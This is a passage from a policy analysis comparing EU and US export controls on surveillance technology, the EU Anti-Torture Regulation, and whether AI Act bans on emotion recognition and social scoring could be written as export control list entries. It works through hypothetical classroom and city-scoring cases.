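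A member state that requires a licence for an unlisted surveillance item normally tells the others, which have 30 working days to review the information and can extend that period by up to 30 more. If another state has already refused a licence for an essentially identical transaction, with the same kind of item and the same end user or recipient, an authority must consult that state before approving the sale. It can still approve the sale but must explain its decision to the other states. The Commission publishes the details of a licence requirement only if all 27 states agree that the requirement should apply. That condition protects commercial secrets and keeps any one state from setting policy for the rest, but it also means that a company in one country may never learn that another country has stopped exports of the same product.

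The surveillance clause covers exports only. The Regulation also controls brokering (arranging sales between countries outside the EU) and technical assistance, but only for the weapons and military uses in Article 4. An EU consultant who trains a foreign security ministry to run surveillance software bought elsewhere therefore needs no licence under the surveillance clause. Some national laws go further, such as Estonia's brokering rules, which also take human rights into account.

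### Case A: emotion recognition in a classroom

Suppose the seller of the classroom product in case A is based in Germany and its customer is a private school outside the EU. The cameras are in plain view, and the school has told the pupils and their parents what the software does.

Some parts of the test are easy to meet. The software could be used on soldiers or prisoners as well as pupils, so it is probably a dual-use item. The pupils are natural persons. If the system stores the video before analysing it, it analyses data from an information system, and the guidelines say such emotion recognition could be covered.

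The classroom software does not meet the export rule's covertness condition, because the pupils know that it is monitoring them and its makers designed it to inform teachers. The guidelines assume that people who know about surveillance can leave or behave differently, but a child cannot simply leave a compulsory lesson. Pupils may well adjust their faces to satisfy the software, but that is part of the harm. The AI Act bans the product in EU schools whether or not the pupils know about it, and a recital gives the imbalance of power in education as one reason for the ban.

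The school might instead tell pupils that the cameras are for security and keep the emotion reports secret. The surveillance would then be covert under the guidelines, because the school would be using the data for a purpose the pupils did not know about. But the school would have chosen to conceal this, and the seller would still have designed the product for open use. It would be different if the seller had designed the system to hide its analysis from pupils, or advertised it for that purpose.

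The end use is the other weak point. Reading the emotions of a whole school every day interferes with the children's privacy, and if hundreds of schools bought the system, the interference would be widespread. One could also cite the EU's domestic ban on the practice as evidence of harm. Van Daalen and colleagues argue similarly about the definition, where they would consider domestic EU policy when deciding whether a technology allows problematic surveillance. But the ban is weaker evidence that a violation is serious. The AI Act's bans do not depend on finding a serious human rights violation in each case, and reporting a bored pupil to a teacher is far from the examples of repression in the guidelines. An authority would probably want evidence of worse consequences, such as punishment or discrimination, before it called the violation serious.

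Awareness is easier to establish than for most products, because the system does nothing except infer emotions, so the seller knows that the school will use it to infer pupils' emotions. But the seller does not know of any intended repression, and reselling the system to many schools through a distributor would make any such intention harder to discover.

| Version of case A | Main purpose is covert surveillance? | Repression or serious violation? | Does the surveillance clause apply? |
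|---|---|---|---|
| The school tells pupils about the analysis | No | Probably not | No |
| The school hides the analysis from pupils | No | Probably not | No |
| A security ministry uses the reports to find disloyal pupils | No | Yes | Probably not |
| The seller designs a hidden version for that ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the seller is aware or the authority informs it |

The third version is the most troubling. The seller and the authority may both know what the ministry plans to do, but neither the duty to notify nor the authority's letter applies unless the product is a cyber-surveillance item. There is a precedent for this kind of sale. In 2019 the Dutch news site De Correspondent reported that two Dutch companies were selling China's Ministry of Public Security facial recognition technology that could recognise emotions and ethnicity. The EU could relax the design test, and critics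 can ask for that in the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* for its overall evaluation of the Regulation.

### National measures under Articles 9 and 10

Article 9 lets a member state prohibit the export of an unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security or human rights, without waiting for the EU to change the surveillance clause. The article does not require covert surveillance, a serious violation or any particular design purpose, so a government could use it to stop all three classroom sales that the surveillance clause misses.

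Nineteen states report measures under Article 9. Many of these only give a minister or committee the power to act, and most of the lists do not concern surveillance. France controls certain helicopters and tear gas, and Lithuania prohibits the export of a long list of industrial goods, including lathes and ball bearings, through its road crossings with non-EU countries. A few measures do cover surveillance. Germany and Spain list monitoring centres and systems that retain call data, both under the code 5A902. Latvia lists software developed for intelligence services and specially designed to extract, destroy or change information covertly. None of the national entries reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Union is for emotion recognition or social scoring.

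Luxembourg has a broader rule. An exporter who knows or suspects that an unlisted item is likely to affect the safeguarding of human rights must inform the government, which decides whether a licence is necessary. The seller in case A might therefore have to report a sale from Luxembourg that it could make from Germany without telling anyone. But the rule depends heavily on the exporter's judgement, and a company that saw its product as a teaching aid would probably not think to report it.

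A single state's measure is easy to avoid if a competitor can sell the same product from elsewhere in the EU. Article 10 was meant to reduce that problem by letting an authority in another state rely on a state's national list once the Commission has published it. If France listed emotion-recognition systems for schools, for example, a Polish seller would need a licence if the Polish authority informed it that the items were or might be intended for uses that raised human rights concerns. Otherwise, it would have no duty under Article 10 to check the French list or report the sale. Article 10 also applies only to published lists of items, so Luxembourg's duty to report does not affect sellers in other countries.

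## US end-use and end-user rules

In the United States, one agency, BIS, writes the rules for unlisted items and issues the licences, whereas the EU's clauses for such items depend on 27 authorities with different triggers. BIS's rules, in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), apply to any item "subject to the EAR", including unlisted (EAR99) items. Broadly, an item is subject to the EAR if it is in the United States, is of US origin (wherever it now is), or was made by a foreign company with enough controlled US content or with certain US technology.

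### Named uses and named users

The first sections of Part 744 deal with weapons. Under BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), the text of the Part as of March 2024, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item will go into nuclear explosives, chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles and drones. If the exporter knows that a part will go into a drone in one of certain countries, the missile section requires a licence when the exporter knows that the drone's range is 300 kilometres or more, or cannot find out the range.

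Other sections concern military buyers. The military end-user rule counts national police as military end users. For Russia and Belarus it covers every item subject to the EAR, but for China and a few other countries it covers only items on a separate list. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* is stricter and covers every item for military intelligence bodies in China, Russia, Venezuela and several other countries. Chinese army units that are not on a US blacklist can therefore buy EAR99 software without a licence, except for the army's intelligence branch.

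BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence by sending an "is informed" letter. The letter can cover one shipment or all sales of specified items to a certain customer, and BIS has to show only an "unacceptable risk" that the items will reach a use the section names. An official can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days, and goods already on their way must stop. In April 2025 the government used this power to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Not receiving a letter does not excuse an exporter who knows about a prohibited use.

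Part 744 also limits what Americans may do. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) made clear that US citizens and companies may need a licence to support weapons programmes or military intelligence bodies even when the item involved is not subject to the EAR. The rule covers an American who arranges a shipment of German equipment from Dubai to such a body. In December 2022 Congress widened the underlying power to cover foreign "military, security, or intelligence services", according to BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). BIS proposed a rule in that document that would use part of the new power, but has not made it final.

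None of these sections lists repression, surveillance or social scoring as an end use. CustomsMobile's *Control Policy*, a copy of the Part's contents as of July 2026, has no section on any of these uses. The only addition since then is a November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely.

### What an exporter has to know

Most of these rules depend on the exporter's "knowledge". The definition, which NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog traces to 1996, covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will occur. Officials may infer that awareness if someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The main US law against foreign bribery has used the same test since 1988, which helps prosecutors pursue companies that pay an agent without asking where the money goes.

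In 2004 BIS proposed replacing "high probability" with a lower threshold, "more likely than not", and judging exporters by what a reasonable person would have realised. The older wording is still in force, so a careless exporter who honestly failed to see the obvious has a better defence than under the proposal.

BIS (2019) publishes "Know Your Customer" guidance with a list of red flags. These include a customer who turns down routine installation and training, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and a product that does not suit the buyer's business, such as sophisticated computers ordered by a small bakery. An exporter that notices a red flag must look into it before shipping. If there are no red flags, it can generally accept what the customer says.

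Compared with EU awareness, US knowledge covers more states of mind but carries a weaker general duty to investigate.

| | US knowledge | EU awareness under the surveillance clause |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Certainty, or awareness of a high probability | Positive knowledge of the intended misuse |
| Duty to investigate | When there is a red flag | In every case, as part of due diligence |
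| Consequence | The exporter needs a licence | The exporter notifies the authority, which decides whether it needs one |
| Uses | Weapons, military and other named uses | Repression and serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law |

Suppose again that a buyer works for a security ministry with a bad record and says the software is for managing traffic. The seller's engineers see that the buyer's specifications make sense only for tracking individuals, and the company ships anyway. An American official could treat that as conscious disregard. A German seller could argue that it never had positive knowledge, although under the guidelines its failure to follow up would count against it. An American seller would still face no penalty under the knowledge rules, because tracking individuals is not one of the uses those rules list.

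Where a rule does apply, the "reason to know" standard can lead to large penalties. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. BIS found that Cadence had "reason to know" that one of its Chinese customers was an alias of a military university on the Entity List. Cadence admitted 61 violations and pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, and the two cases cost it a combined $140 million.

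### Human rights as a reason to refuse

The US control list includes "crime control" items such as police restraints, fingerprint equipment and polygraphs. Exporters need a licence to send them to most destinations outside a group of close allies. BIS generally approves applications unless there is civil disorder in the country or a risk that the buyer will use the item to violate human rights. In October 2020 it extended that review to nearly all other items that require a licence and could help the recipient commit abuses, specifically mentioning censorship and surveillance. In 2024 it proposed adding some facial recognition systems to the crime control category.

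This makes human rights a factor in far more US licensing decisions than just those on crime control items. But officials weigh human rights only when some other rule already requires a licence. Selling an EAR99 program to an ordinary buyer in an ordinary country doesn't require one, so officials never review the sale.

### The Entity List

The Entity List is a public list of foreign organisations. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed organisation any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, unless its entry says otherwise. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) section *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, the government must have reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts", that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant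 risk of becoming involved. Those interests expressly include "the protection of human rights throughout the world". The same section lets BIS write to a seller about an unlisted buyer on the same grounds.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions May Be Imposed for Human Rights Violations* covers the March 2023 rule that added the human rights wording and 11 entries. BIS said the wording confirmed a long-standing position and cited a 2022 appeals court decision involving a textile company accused of using forced labour. The court declined to suspend the company's listing while the case continued, which is good support for BIS's authority but not a final ruling.

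By then BIS had been listing organisations on these grounds for more than three years. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed 28 Chinese organisations on 9 October 2019 over the repression of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies, including the regional public security bureau and a police college. The other eight were companies that BIS accused of enabling the abuses: the camera makers Dahua and Hikvision, the AI firms iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu, and two smaller companies, Meiya Pico and Yixin. Baker McKenzie's *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations* (2019) described this as apparently the first time BIS had used the list against companies in this way.

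The listings cover everything subject to the EAR, with no licence exceptions. BIS reviews a few categories case by case, such as protective gear against chemical agents, and presumes it will refuse the rest. It did not have to define surveillance software or show that a particular chip would end up in a camera in Xinjiang. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which names to list. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

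The list restricts what these companies can buy from the United States. It does not stop Hikvision from selling cameras to other police forces or an American firm from selling similar software to a buyer that BIS hasn't listed.

### Reach abroad

US export rules continue to apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and changing its user or use within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either can require a US licence. For example, the rules cover a distributor in Chile that resells an American server to a listed buyer in Chile, even though the server never crosses another border.

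US end-use and end-user rules can also cover foreign-made goods. Miller & Chevalier report that in June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that two German subsidiaries had produced. The products required a US licence under one of the "foreign direct product" rules because the plants used equipment derived from US technology and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users.

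Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This applies wherever the company operates, so an exporter needs a licence to supply chips for a data centre in Norway run by a Chinese group's subsidiary.

Exporters had come to doubt whether the headquarters requirement still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved it into a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, and that May BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the requirement had survived because it predated the scheme. The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*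 (2026), formally rescinded the scheme and again described the requirement as in force.

Without the headquarters test, a company could avoid the controls by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. The test makes more work for exporters, who have to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent, as Crowell & Moring (2026) advise. Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing* pointed out that BIS had not explained how to determine where a company has its headquarters. The test can also give odd results. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began in January 2026 to consider some chip exports to buyers in China case by case, but kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere, so the same Chinese group had a better chance of a licence for Shanghai than for Oslo.

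The AI Act ties its bans to the Union market, but a control can instead follow an organisation, as the headquarters rule does. That rule covers only a narrow range of listed hardware, so it would not reach an EAR99 program.

### What has changed since January 2025

The second Trump administration has kept the structure of Part 744 and enforced it heavily. Miller & Chevalier count 143 additions to the Entity List and one removal in 2025, and no changes in the first half of 2026. Nearly all of the 2019 Xinjiang listings have therefore survived. Miller & Chevalier do not attribute any of the new listings to human rights, but they do not discuss each one.

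The administration has loosened export controls in other areas. In September 2025 it withdrew most of a 2024 rule on civilian firearms, including a presumption of refusal for 36 countries the government had considered high-risk. The rule was based partly on concern that foreign buyers would misuse the guns.

BIS has also hesitated over whether to cover subsidiaries. An Entity List entry has traditionally covered only the organisation it names, which is why five of the 11 entries in March 2023 were Hikvision subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. Within weeks it suspended the change as part of trade negotiations with China, an uncomfortable position for a human rights measure. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. If the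 suspension ends then, exports to many more subsidiaries of the Xinjiang companies will need licences without BIS having to list each subsidiary.

### Case B: a scoring platform for a city

If the EU seller in case B wrote its platform in Europe, US law would usually not apply, even to a sale to an organisation on the Entity List. To test the US rules, suppose instead that the seller is in Denver and the platform is EAR99.

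| Buyer | US licence needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A city government that is not on the Entity List, in a country without an embargo | No | Social scoring is not a named end use |
| The same city, after BIS writes to the seller about a human rights risk | Yes | BIS can require a licence for an unlisted buyer |
| A Xinjiang police bureau | Yes, with refusal likely | The 2019 listings |
| The national police of Russia | Yes | The military end-user rule covers every item |
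| A city government in North Korea | Yes | US embargo |

In the first row, the seller's knowledge makes no difference, because the knowledge standard applies only to uses the rules name, and they do not name this one. The seller would need no licence even if the contract stated that residents with low scores would lose their flats over unpaid parking fines, and even if the seller had built that feature itself.

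The Entity List suits this case better than the classroom product in case A because the only buyer is a public body, which BIS could list. A letter to the seller would be quicker, but it would bind only the companies that received one, and a competitor could take over the contract. Both measures require specific facts about the buyer. BIS may act on a significant risk of future abuse, so it does not have to wait for the first evictions, but the best evidence will appear once the city is running the platform.

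JD Supra's *BIS Publishes Proposed Revisions to EAR* describes another 2024 proposal, which came closest to a general rule. It would have required licences for sales to "foreign-security end users", broadly bodies with the power to arrest, detain, monitor or search people. BIS has not adopted it either. The definition would probably have covered a city's police department but not its housing office. The draft rule applied only to items on the control list, so even the police department could have bought the EAR99 platform without a licence.

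## A ban that did become a trade control: torture equipment

The EU already has a trade law against torture. *Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2019), often called the Anti-Torture Regulation, aims to prevent torture and executions outside the EU by controlling trade in the goods that officials use for them. It replaced a 2005 law that Omega Research Foundation, a British group that studies police and prison equipment, describes as introducing the first binding regional controls on the trade in tools of torture.

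The Regulation defines torture as severe physical or mental suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, for reasons such as getting a confession, with at least the consent of a public official. International law bans torture in all circumstances, but export officials can't check for it because it hasn't happened when the goods leave. The EU therefore listed goods and placed each in one of three annexes according to its other uses. The Regulation has no catch-all clause, so it doesn't control unlisted items that torturers use, such as plastic bags or buckets.

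Unlike the AI Act, which applies only within the EU, the Regulation covers only trade with countries outside it. It has no similar controls within the Union because no member state has the death penalty and all of them must outlaw torture anyway. Its stated justification is that it protects public morals and stops EU businesses from profiting from executions or torture. On that reasoning, the EU does not have to show that an exported shock belt endangers anyone in Europe.

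### Goods with no lawful use

Annex II lists goods with "no practical use" except for executions, torture or other ill-treatment. The EU bans their export, import and transit, whatever their origin. The list includes gallows, electric chairs, thumbscrews, spiked batons, and electric shock belts for prisoners. A museum can get permission to display such an item for its historical significance, but no member state gave that permission in 2024.

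Most entries describe an object that a customs officer could recognise, and notes exclude similar objects. The current wording is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2025). It bans restraint chairs with shackles, but not those with only straps or belts. It bans the sjambok, a heavy whip, but exempts whips that herders traditionally use on animals. The entry for devices that release tear gas or pepper spray inside prisons exempts fog machines that shops install against burglars.

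Whether an object has a lawful use is partly a matter of judgement. Police in India carry lathis, long flexible batons, as ordinary equipment, yet the EU banned trade in them in 2025 as unsuitable for police use. In the same year it moved gang chains, which hold several prisoners together, from the licensing list to the banned list. The European Commission explains the move in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of 21.5.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2025) by citing the UN's rules on the treatment of prisoners. Those rules prohibit restraints that are inherently degrading or painful, because standard hand or leg restraints can serve any legitimate purpose. The EU's test was therefore whether any legitimate job required a gang chain, rather than whether a prison could find a use for one.

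### Equipment that police may use lawfully

Annex III covers equipment used mainly by police, and other goods whose design and technical features create a material risk of torture. Exporters need a licence for these goods, which include stun guns, leg cuffs, spit hoods, pepper spray, water cannons and launchers for rubber bullets. Some entries set limits as measurable as any on the Wassenaar lists. Ordinary handcuffs need no licence if they measure between 150 and 280 millimetres from end to end when locked, have cuffs of a normal size, and have not been modified to cause pain. Pepper mixtures need a licence if they contain a solvent and at least 0.3% of the active substance, although a note exempts sauces and soups.

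The national authority must refuse the licence if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a police force, or anyone else in a country outside the EU, might use the goods for torture or other ill-treatment. It must consider judgments by international courts and findings by the UN, the Council of Europe and the EU, and it may consider reports by human rights groups. This duty to refuse is stricter than the Dual-Use Regulation's surveillance clause, which leaves the authority free to approve the sale. What the exporter knows or suspects also matters less, since a company that sells stun guns needs a licence even if it has no suspicion of the buyer.

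### Brokers, trainers and advertisers

The Anti-Torture Regulation covers brokering and technical assistance, which the surveillance clause leaves out. A Spanish broker may not arrange the sale of shock belts from a factory in one non-EU country to a prison in another, even though the belts never enter the EU. For stun guns or execution drugs, the broker would need a licence. Technical assistance, such as repairs, manufacturing advice or instruction, is likewise banned for Annex II goods such as shock belts and requires a licence for stun guns and execution drugs. The licence requirement exempts information in the public domain, but the ban does not.

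The EU also bans training people to use Annex II goods, and bans displaying them at trade fairs in the Union if the display promotes sales to other countries. A European magazine may not sell advertising space for thumbscrews to a foreign manufacturer. Member states can add their own restrictions on transport, finance and insurance.

These rules apply to people who provide the service from within the Union, so they don't cover a German broker who does the same work from an office in Dubai. The Regulation requires the Commission to consider, in its periodic reviews, whether the rules should also cover what EU nationals do abroad.

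### Medicines for lethal injection

Annex IV applies to drugs that prisons could use for executions. It names amobarbital, pentobarbital, secobarbital and thiopental, with the sodium salt of each, and covers similar barbiturate anaesthetics and products containing them. Doctors use these drugs for anaesthesia and sedation, and vets use some of them too. The drugs are the same whatever their purpose, so no technical description could separate those meant for executions from those meant for medical or veterinary use.

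The EU can list a product only if a country with the death penalty has already used it for executions or approved it for that purpose. The list also excludes goods that are not essential to killing someone, such as standard furniture in an execution chamber.

Most of the remaining rules are meant to keep hospitals supplied with the drugs. Under a general authorisation, exporters need no individual licence for countries that have abolished the death penalty for all crimes and confirmed this in an international commitment. A manufacturer that uses the authorisation must have a contract with its distributor. The distributor's customers must promise not to use the drugs for executions or pass them to anyone who will, and must impose the same terms on the next buyer. For other countries, an authority can issue a global licence, valid for one to three years, that covers repeated shipments to named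 customers. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the drugs might be used in an execution. It must also refuse if the exporter cannot give enough information about who will use them and how.

The United States is not on the general authorisation's list of countries, and these rules were meant to matter most there. The EU controls began on 21 December 2011, according to the European Commission (2014). They made a single rule out of separate decisions that companies and national governments had already taken. Britain restricted exports of thiopental to the United States in late 2010. In January 2011 Hospira, the only American manufacturer, gave up thiopental because Italy, where it had planned to make the drug, wanted a guarantee that prisons would not get it. That summer the Danish company Lundbeck stopped its distributors from supplying pentobarbital to prisons that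 carry out executions.

American states found substitutes. Some bought pentobarbital from pharmacies that mix drugs to order, and passed laws to keep their suppliers secret. Others switched to midazolam, a sedative that belongs to a different chemical family and is not on the EU list, and in 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas. Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, but court challenges and a decline in death sentences also contributed. They rose to more than 40 in 2025. The European restrictions probably caused delays and forced states to change their methods, but determined states still carried out executions.

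Missouri's 2013 plan to use propofol in an execution shows how awkward it is to control a general-purpose product. Hospitals use this anaesthetic every day, and American hospitals imported most of their supply from Europe. The execution would have allowed the EU to add propofol to its list of controlled goods. Doctors warned of shortages, the governor postponed the execution, and Missouri went back to pentobarbital. The threat worked because so many patients depended on the drug, but carrying it out could have harmed them. The EU has still not listed propofol.

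### Licences, updates and the search for a treaty

Member states granted 248 licences in 2024 and refused two, according to the European Commission's *Export authorisations in 2024* (2025). One refusal concerned irritant spray for Chile and the other pentobarbital for Israel. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Report from the Commission* (2025) lists 166 licences for police equipment and 82 for medicines. Germany issued 179 of the 248. None of the medicine licences was for the United States.

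From 2017 to 2024, authorities granted 2,041 licences and refused 57, just under 3% of the total. A low refusal rate can mean that authorities are lenient, or that exporters don't apply when they expect a refusal. The published figures don't show which. They list Iran and Iraq among the approved destinations for irritant sprays and similar weapons, but they don't match destinations with end users, so an outsider can't tell whether a police force or a foreign embassy received the weapons. They also leave out exports under the general authorisation, which may be a large part of the trade in medicines. The Commission considers the numbers too small to support firm conclusions.

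The Commission can change the lists by delegated act without waiting for an international regime to agree, so Russia cannot veto a change. A member state can ask it to add police equipment, and the Commission then has 20 weeks to start the procedure or explain why it won't. In urgent cases a change can take effect at once.

In practice the lists change slowly. Officials discussed a draft of the latest revision, the first broad one since 2016, in November 2023, and the new lists took effect on 20 August 2025. Public consultation on the draft drew six responses, one of them from a company, far fewer than the US proposal on intrusion software. Few European companies seem to have much money at stake in torture equipment, which must have made the law easier to pass and extend.

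The Commission's last full review dates from July 2020. The next was due by 31 July 2025, and in May 2025 the Commission still called it forthcoming. In Omega Research Foundation's *European Union Significantly Strengthens Region-Wide Efforts to End the Torture Trade* (2025), a coalition of anti-torture organisations asked the EU to use that review to ban direct-contact shock weapons and to control ordinary handcuffs and police batons.

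The United Nations has made less progress. The EU, Argentina and Mongolia launched an Alliance for Torture-Free Trade in 2017, and in 2019 the General Assembly asked for a study of possible common standards. In 2023 Alice Edwards, the UN's Special Rapporteur on Torture, named 20 types of equipment that states should prohibit, proposed a second list of goods to regulate, and recommended an international instrument on the trade, according to the European Commission's *Activities and consultations of the Anti-Torture Coordination Group* (2025). In July 2025 the anti-torture coalition was still calling for a UN mandate to work on a treaty.

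The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the subject in 2021. It is now considering changes to the recommendation's appendices, according to Omega Research Foundation's *Trade in goods used for the death penalty* (2026).

### The sorting test

The Regulation's lists imply a general test that it never states. The EU first asks whether an item has a lawful use. If it does, the EU asks whether someone can recognise the harmful use before export, from the item or the buyer.

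| Item | Lawful use? | What reveals the harmful use? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric chair | No | The item itself | Trade ban |
| Stun gun | Yes | The buyer's record | Licence |
| Pentobarbital | Yes, in medicine | The buyer, and whether its country has the death penalty | Licence, with easier terms for medical trade |
| Plastic bag | Yes | Neither the item nor the buyer | No control |

The medicine rules work as well as they do because the harmful use is narrow. Only governments carry out lawful executions, usually through a prison department that is easy to identify, so a manufacturer can tell its distributors not to supply it. Separating harmful buyers from legitimate ones is harder for police equipment, because the force that misuses a stun gun often also has a legitimate need for it. An AI system for reading emotions would raise the questions of whether the same product serves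 both lawful and prohibited uses and whether the same buyer might use it for both.

### Where the analogy with software is weak

The Regulation defines export as the departure of goods from the EU's customs territory. Each entry in Annexes II and III has customs codes, and if an exporter declares listed goods without a licence, customs officers must detain them. Software usually leaves as a download, so there is no customs declaration and there are no goods to detain. Even where the download legally counts as an export, the authorities depend largely on the exporter to tell them about it.

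Goods can also be counted, so an authority can compare an order for thiopental with the amount a hospital normally uses. A prison that has used up its stock, or let it expire, has to find a supplier again, so cutting off supply has an effect even after earlier sales. But a customer with a copy of a program can make as many more as it likes, and may never need the seller again.

Finally, unlike thumbscrews, software can gain new functions after export. A company could export a harmless records program and add a scoring function in an update a year later, or the customer's own programmers could write one.

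## Trying to write each ban as a control list entry

The EU can ban exports of gang chains and license exports of stun guns because a customs officer can recognise both without knowing what the buyer will do with them. Similarly, an engineer should be able to tell whether an AI system is covered by a control list entry by comparing the system with the entry. Article 5 of the AI Act was not drafted to meet that test, and its bans mix facts about a system with facts about where people use it, why, and with what result.

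The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) make it easier to separate these facts, because they split each ban into conditions and give examples of what is and isn't banned. They date from February 2025, so they don't cover the bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, which the EU added later. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but an official rewriting a ban for export purposes would probably start from them.

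| Ban | What an engineer could find in the product | What depends on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition (f) | It infers a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data | Use at work or in education; medical or safety reasons |
| Social scoring (c) | It scores, ranks or labels people on their behaviour or traits, using data gathered over time | Bad treatment because of the score; whether that treatment is unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate |
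| Face scraping (e) | It collects faces from the internet or CCTV without selecting particular people, for a database that can identify them | Very little |
| Real-time identification (h) | It identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement and without significant delay, by checking them against a database | Use in a public place; use for law enforcement; the exceptions |

The European Union's *Article 5* also defines some acts of supply by their purpose. Under entries (d) to (g), putting a system into service breaks the ban only if the supplier does so "for this specific purpose".

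The trial entries below are hypothetical. Each uses the phrase "specially designed" to exclude ordinary software, so each also depends to some extent on what the maker intended.

### Emotion recognition

A broad entry could leave out schools and workplaces altogether:

> Software specially designed to infer the emotions or intentions of individuals from biometric data, except software that infers only physical states such as pain or fatigue.

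The Commission's guidelines would make this fairly easy to apply. Biometric data include a person's face, voice, posture and way of typing, but not the words they write, so software that judges the tone of an article would not be covered. A system infers an emotion if it concludes that someone is happy, but not if it only notes that they are smiling.

A numerical threshold would be hard to add. An accuracy threshold, the obvious choice, would leave the less accurate products uncontrolled, and a product that often mistakes concentration for boredom may do more harm to a pupil than an accurate one. A recital of the AI Act expresses serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, including their limited reliability. The entry therefore has to cover any product built to infer emotions, however badly it does so.

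The broad entry would catch a lot of lawful trade. The European Commission mentions emotion recognition in advertising, in entertainment, in detecting depression and autism, and in call centres that want to know when a customer is getting angry. All of this software would need an export licence, although the AI Act lets companies sell it in the EU. The Commission limits the ban's exception for therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements, so an entry could exclude devices with that mark. The safety exception would be harder to write into an entry because it depends on the worker's job. An employer may not measure whether an office worker is bored, but may do so if the worker operates machinery and a lapse in concentration would be dangerous.

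The entry would also miss some harmful trade. A seller could export software that only counts smiles, frowns and glances out of the window, and leave the school to write the rule that turns these counts into "bored". The seller could also claim the exception for fatigue, since a tired pupil and a bored one can look much the same on camera.

A narrower entry could add the words "for use in workplaces or educational institutions". It would catch the classroom product in case A, with its reports to teachers, whether or not the school told the pupils about the analysis. In that respect it would do better than the surveillance clause in the Dual-Use Regulation. But the seller could remove the features made for schools and sell the rest as a general tool. The Commission's own examples show how little may separate the two versions:

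- A call centre may track its customers' anger by voice, but not its employees'. Both voices are on the same call.
- A supermarket may use cameras to spot a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, but may not use them to check whether its cashiers are happy.
- A language-learning app may read the emotions of someone studying at home. If a college requires its students to use the app, the ban applies.
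- A drama school may use emotion recognition in role-play exercises, as long as the results can't affect students' marks.

In each of these examples, the same product could serve both a banned use and a permitted one. The seller of the call-analysis software could truthfully describe it as a tool for dealing with angry customers, and the narrower entry would not cover it.

### Social scoring

The technical part of the social scoring ban gives an entry like this:

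> Software specially designed to give individual people a score, rank or label based on data about their behaviour or personal characteristics, gathered over a period of time from two or more areas of life.

This describes much ordinary business software. Banks combine several kinds of data to detect fraud, lenders do so to assess borrowers, and hospitals may combine records from different sources to reach a diagnosis. The Commission lists all of these as lawful if the data are relevant and any unfavorable treatment is proportionate.

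The drafter could try to exclude them by covering only scores for "general trustworthiness". One of the Commission's examples would fit. In it, a municipality scores its residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from people with low scores, partly because they returned library books late, put rubbish out on the wrong day or didn't volunteer enough. The platform in case B is very similar. But most of the Commission's other examples look like routine administration:

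- A tax authority chooses which returns to inspect, using income and property but also social habits and internet connections.
- A welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or a claimant's behaviour on social platforms.
- A labour agency decides who deserves help finding work, using age and education but also marital status and chronic illness.

A company selling to any of these customers would call its product fraud detection or case management, so the entry for "general trustworthiness" would not cover it.

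The products are hard to describe because the ban depends on how the data relate to the decision. Unpaid parking fines are relevant to an application for a parking permit but have little to do with one for a flat, yet the offices handling the two applications could receive the same score. The tax authority could bring its system closer to complying with the law by deleting two columns of data. According to the Commission, authorities may use data on people's behaviour in a refugee camp to decide on resettlement if the procedures are fair. The ban may apply, however, if they monitor the camp with cameras and motion sensors to predict who will abscond.

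Whether the ban applies also depends on how officials use the score. If they combine it with their own assessment, the ban applies only when the score plays a sufficiently important part in the decision. Two cities could buy the same platform, and only the one whose clerks relied on its scores would break the law.

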